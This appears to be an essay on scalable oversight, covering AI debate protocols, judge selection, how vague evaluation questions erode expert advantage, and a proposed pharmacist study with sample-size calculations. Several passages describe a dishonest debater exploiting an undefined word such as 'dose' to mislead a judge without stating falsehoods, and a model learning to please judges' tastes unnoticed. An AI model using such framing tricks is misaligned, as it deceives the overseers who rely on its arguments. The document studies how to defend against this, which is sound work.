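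Khan and colleagues also classified the causes of their human judges' mistakes. Their 13 categories include poor quotations and inattentive judges but not misunderstanding the question, as one would expect after the ambiguous questions were removed. An inexpensive next step would be to run the same debates on questions that annotators had rated as ambiguous, and to compare strong and weak judges on both kinds. The two sets would need to be matched for difficulty, because the ambiguous questions may also be harder.

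The experiments are more informative about procedure, because debate is itself a procedure. When judges had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-3.5, but that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better answering alone. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their experiments, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A judge therefore has to be able to check an argument but not so strong that it doesn't need one. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, and they don't know whether the same holds for tasks that a program can't check.

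### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a plan for AI agents to do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The paper calls a research task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

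A task can be fuzzy even when its question is fairly precise, if the procedure for answering it is loose. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising a bus in a photograph as fuzzy because it is hard to say exactly what makes something a bus, yet nearly everyone can answer "Is there a bus in this picture?" They worry about fuzzy tasks where people's judgement is also systematically wrong, because training on human approval then teaches a model to repeat the mistakes.

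Splitting a fuzzy task into parts may not remove the fuzziness. For example, a judge deciding whether a new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) might have to say how relevant a particular experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols assume one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly, but that experts are likely to disagree about some of them. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of safety research is still unknown.

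Asking raters whether an experiment is "relevant" is vague, since the word could mean that the experiment used a similar model or that its result would be surprising if the new model were harmless. A designer can fix this by asking, "How likely is this result if the model is scheming, and how likely if it is not?" But two careful researchers who understand that question the same way might still answer the first part with 30% and 60% because they weigh the evidence differently, and nobody may be able to show which answer is closer to the truth.

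Someone also has to combine the answers. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe provide much less reassurance if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption than if their results are independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols have no good way of accounting for such shared assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that theorists have concentrated on rules for what debaters may do and how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A judge can follow these procedural rules perfectly and still judge the wrong thing.

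### How small misreadings add up

Suppose a hospital splits the question of whether an answer is safe into ten subquestions, and a judge has a 95% chance of reading each one as intended. If the misreadings are independent, the chance of reading all ten as intended is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To raise this to 95%, the hospital would need a 99.5% chance on each subquestion.

The effect on expertise is just as large. Suppose the final verdict is right only if all ten subquestions are answered correctly. Suppose also that experts correctly answer 95% of the subquestions they read correctly, that novices correctly answer 70%, and that any misread subquestion gets a wrong answer.

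| Chance of a right verdict | Every subquestion read as intended | 95% chance of reading each as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 36% |
| Novice | 3% | 2% |
| Expert advantage | 57 points | 34 points |

This much vagueness would reduce the experts' advantage by only 5% on a single question, but by 40% over ten. If vague wording reduces that advantage at all, decomposition can make the loss much larger.

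These figures depend on whether misreadings occur together and how often they lead to wrong answers. If a single undefined word causes all the misreadings, the judge reads either all ten subquestions correctly or none, and the chance of reading all ten correctly is 95%. If no two misreadings occur together, that chance is 50%. Many misreadings are also harmless. If a misread question still gets the right answer 80% of the time, a judge who makes no other mistakes gets each subquestion right 99% of the time and all ten right about 90% of the time.

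Debate could reduce the problem, because the judge may only have to settle the one subquestion on which the debaters disagree. A judge who reads each subquestion correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of misreading at least one of ten independent subquestions. A dishonest debater who can guess which one will try to move the argument there, so the chance of a misreading could be higher than the 5% expected if the disputed subquestion were picked at random.

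### Winning on an undefined word

Suppose two debaters argue about the chatbot that recommended 1 gram of painkiller every four hours. The judge has to decide whether "the dose is within the licensed maximum". One debater says it is, and quotes the leaflet's limit of 1 gram at a time. The other points out that six doses a day come to 6 grams, and quotes the leaflet's daily limit of 4 grams. If the judge takes "dose" to mean a single dose, the first debater wins without saying anything false, even though a patient who followed the chatbot's advice would exceed the daily limit.

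A tool that verifies quotations would not prevent this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it. A protocol may therefore verify that a statement is true while the judge still draws the conclusion a debater has chosen. A pharmacist would probably object to the first debater's argument, but scalable oversight is meant for subjects in which the judge lacks that kind of expertise.

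Several rules could make it harder for debaters to exploit an ambiguous question. The simplest is that the asker defines the main terms before the debate and the debaters may not redefine them, although nobody can foresee every word that will matter. Debaters could also be required to say at the start what would prove them wrong. In a debate about a drug's dose, for example, one might say "a single dose above 1 gram" and the other "a daily total of 4 grams or less", which would show that they are answering different questions. The asker could then say which question was intended before the judge hears any arguments.

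Carro and colleagues required debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, consistent with a broader position on the topic. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous language and say the same thing in different words. All their debates used the rule, so we can't tell how much it helped.

The evidence on letting judges ask questions is mixed. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. Letting a judge ask questions throughout fixed the problem in their next debate. But Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who could not. The two results are compatible, because the questions Khan's judges had to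 answer were chosen to be unambiguous and left little to clear up.

A designer could let debaters report that a dispute depends on the meaning of a word. A losing debater would then have a reason to claim ambiguity, so the designer would have to limit the number of such claims or penalise those that the question's author rejects.

### Choosing and training judges

Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", the equivalent of superforecasters. They stress that skill at judging arguments may be quite different from subject knowledge, and may carry over to new subjects where knowledge does not. Their intuition, which they say needs testing, is that debate has a threshold of judge quality. Good judges would get better with debate, while a judge who readily accepts flattering or prejudiced arguments would teach the debaters to produce more of them.

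Selecting good judges is difficult when there are no known answers to test them on. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. This was reasonable for unambiguous questions. On a vague question, the same filter would favour whichever reading was most popular and might remove the few people who had understood the question as its author meant it.

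An influential early result suggested that ordinary people could oversee a model fairly easily. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult questions than either the people or the assistant alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the assistant when they didn't, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

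Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most people could not answer, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI system was right most of the time, but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with the model and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. The half who had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

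In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Those who also received the model's suggestions about what to check got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

These questions were precise, so precise wording is not enough. Someone may understand exactly what a judge has to decide about contract law and still be unable to decide it. Participants who reported medical, legal or language-construction experience did not do significantly better either, but they only reported whether they had experience, and their skill was not tested. The models in both experiments are also old by current standards. A stronger model would be wrong less often, and its mistakes might be even harder to spot.

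### Design choices and what they cost

Designers should usually define the evaluation question precisely before recruiting many experts. Otherwise they may pay a hundred specialists to each apply their own interpretation of "good", as some RLHF projects in effect did with cheaper raters. But writing a precise question takes expertise too. A practical compromise is to hire two or three experts first, have them judge perhaps 50 outputs and argue about the results, and recruit the rest once they have settled the wording. This delays the project, and the first experts may settle on the wrong question. Keeping one general question, such as "Is anything else wrong with this?", lets later judges report what the first experts missed.

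Once the target is fixed, the designer can let experts judge without set rules wherever they do better that way. Radiologists who scored prostate scans on overall impression did better than with the original fixed criteria, while clinical checklists mostly seem to work well. The only safe way to decide is to try both approaches on items with known answers. Judging without set rules is harder to audit and harder to hand over to cheaper raters. It may also let a model learn to please the judges' tastes unnoticed, because there are no written criteria to compare its work with.

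Testing comprehension separately from skill also helps. A comprehension item might be, "If someone takes 1 gram at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, which total should you compare with the limit?" Anyone who has understood the instructions can answer this without knowing pharmacology. A skill item would be a question about a real drug, with the target stated plainly. Judges who fail the comprehension items need clearer instructions, and those who fail the skill items need training or replacing. A single test of agreement with the researchers, like the one used for InstructGPT, doesn't distinguish between these failures. Separate tests take longer to write and use up paid time that judges could spend on real work.

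Judges should be able to report that a question is unclear. They will miss many problems, since people in the survey experiments seldom looked up a definition unless told to make sure they had understood. Some will also report difficult questions as unclear to avoid answering them, which designers can measure by including hard but clear questions and counting how often judges report them. Each report also leaves one fewer judgement. When Khan and colleagues dropped debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94%, but they lost about a third of the questions. Reports of unclear wording should at least help designers improve the questions, whereas low confidence may only mean that the case is hard.

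### An experiment to fill the table

None of these choices is based on an experiment that varied both the skill of human judges and the precision of the evaluation question in an oversight task. In a pilot, pharmacists and adults without medical training could rate chatbot answers about medicines. Half of each group, chosen at random, would answer "Is this advice acceptable?" The others would answer "Would following this advice take the patient above the licensed maximum in any 24 hours?"

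Nobody would get the leaflets or a method of calculation, so the procedure would be equally loose for everyone. The researchers would use the leaflets to score all the answers against the 24-hour limit, and would announce this target before collecting data. They would also measure each person's skill with a separate test instead of relying on job titles.

Some details matter more than they seem to:

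- Each person should see only one wording, because nobody can forget the precise question after reading it.
- Comprehension tests should come at the end, since they would reveal the target to the group with the vague wording. At that point the researchers can also ask what people took the question to mean, which gives a direct estimate of *p* in the model of misreading.
- The answers should be a random sample of real ones. If the researchers picked only cases where the two readings conflict, the vague wording would look worse than it usually is.

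A reference standard is harder to choose for tasks closer to real oversight. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing protocols on tasks that are easy for experts to judge and hard for non-experts, and treating the experts' verdicts as correct. That would not work for testing whether expertise helps, because the experts would be scored against their own verdicts. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ends. This would take longer to set up, but the correct answers would not depend on either group's judgment.

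The main practical problem is size. If about 70% of judgements are correct, the number needed in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction at the usual 5% level is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.15² ≈ 293

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power, and 0.7 × 0.3 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgement. The 4 comes from combining the averages of four cells, each with its own random error, to estimate the interaction. To compare all experts with all novices, the researchers could pool the two wordings, which would cut the variance to a quarter of the interaction's.

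| Size of effect | Judgements per cell for a main effect | For an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 26 | 105 |
| 15 points | 73 | 293 |
| 10 points | 165 | 659 |

A much smaller study could easily give misleading results. Carro and colleagues planned for at least 20 people per cell, enough to detect a "medium" interaction in their larger design. By the same definition, a medium interaction in a two-by-two experiment at 70% accuracy is about 46 percentage points.

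These numbers also assume that the judgements are independent, and several ratings by one person are not. Someone who is careless, or who has misread the question, will tend to repeat the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then *m* ratings from that person are worth only *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here is what that means for the 15-point interaction if ρ is 0.1:

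| Ratings per person | Worth in independent ratings | People per cell | Ratings per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 83 | 415 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 39 | 1,170 |

Asking each pharmacist for 30 ratings instead of one would require far fewer pharmacists but four times as many ratings. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers, the four cells would cost about $20,500 with one rating per person and $82,000 with 30, before allowing for pharmacists' higher pay.

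The correlation is also likely to be higher under the vague wording, because a person who misreads the question does so in all their ratings. In the model of misreading, suppose 40% of experts take the intended reading and are right 95% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. This alone gives a correlation of about 0.22, so 30 ratings by one expert would provide only as much information as about four independent ratings. The researchers could run a small first stage to estimate the correlation, then decide how many people to recruit.

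In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, results varied much more between questions than between people. If everyone rated the same ten chatbot answers, an apparent effect of wording could come from one or two unusual answers. Researchers should therefore spread the ratings over a few hundred answers and treat both people and answers as sources of random variation in the analysis.

Even the full experiment could not prove that expertise helps only when the question is precisely specified. With 293 independent judgements per cell, the margin of error on the experts' advantage under vague wording would be about 7 points either way. If the measured advantage were zero, the true advantage could still be large enough to justify hiring pharmacists for dangerous drugs.
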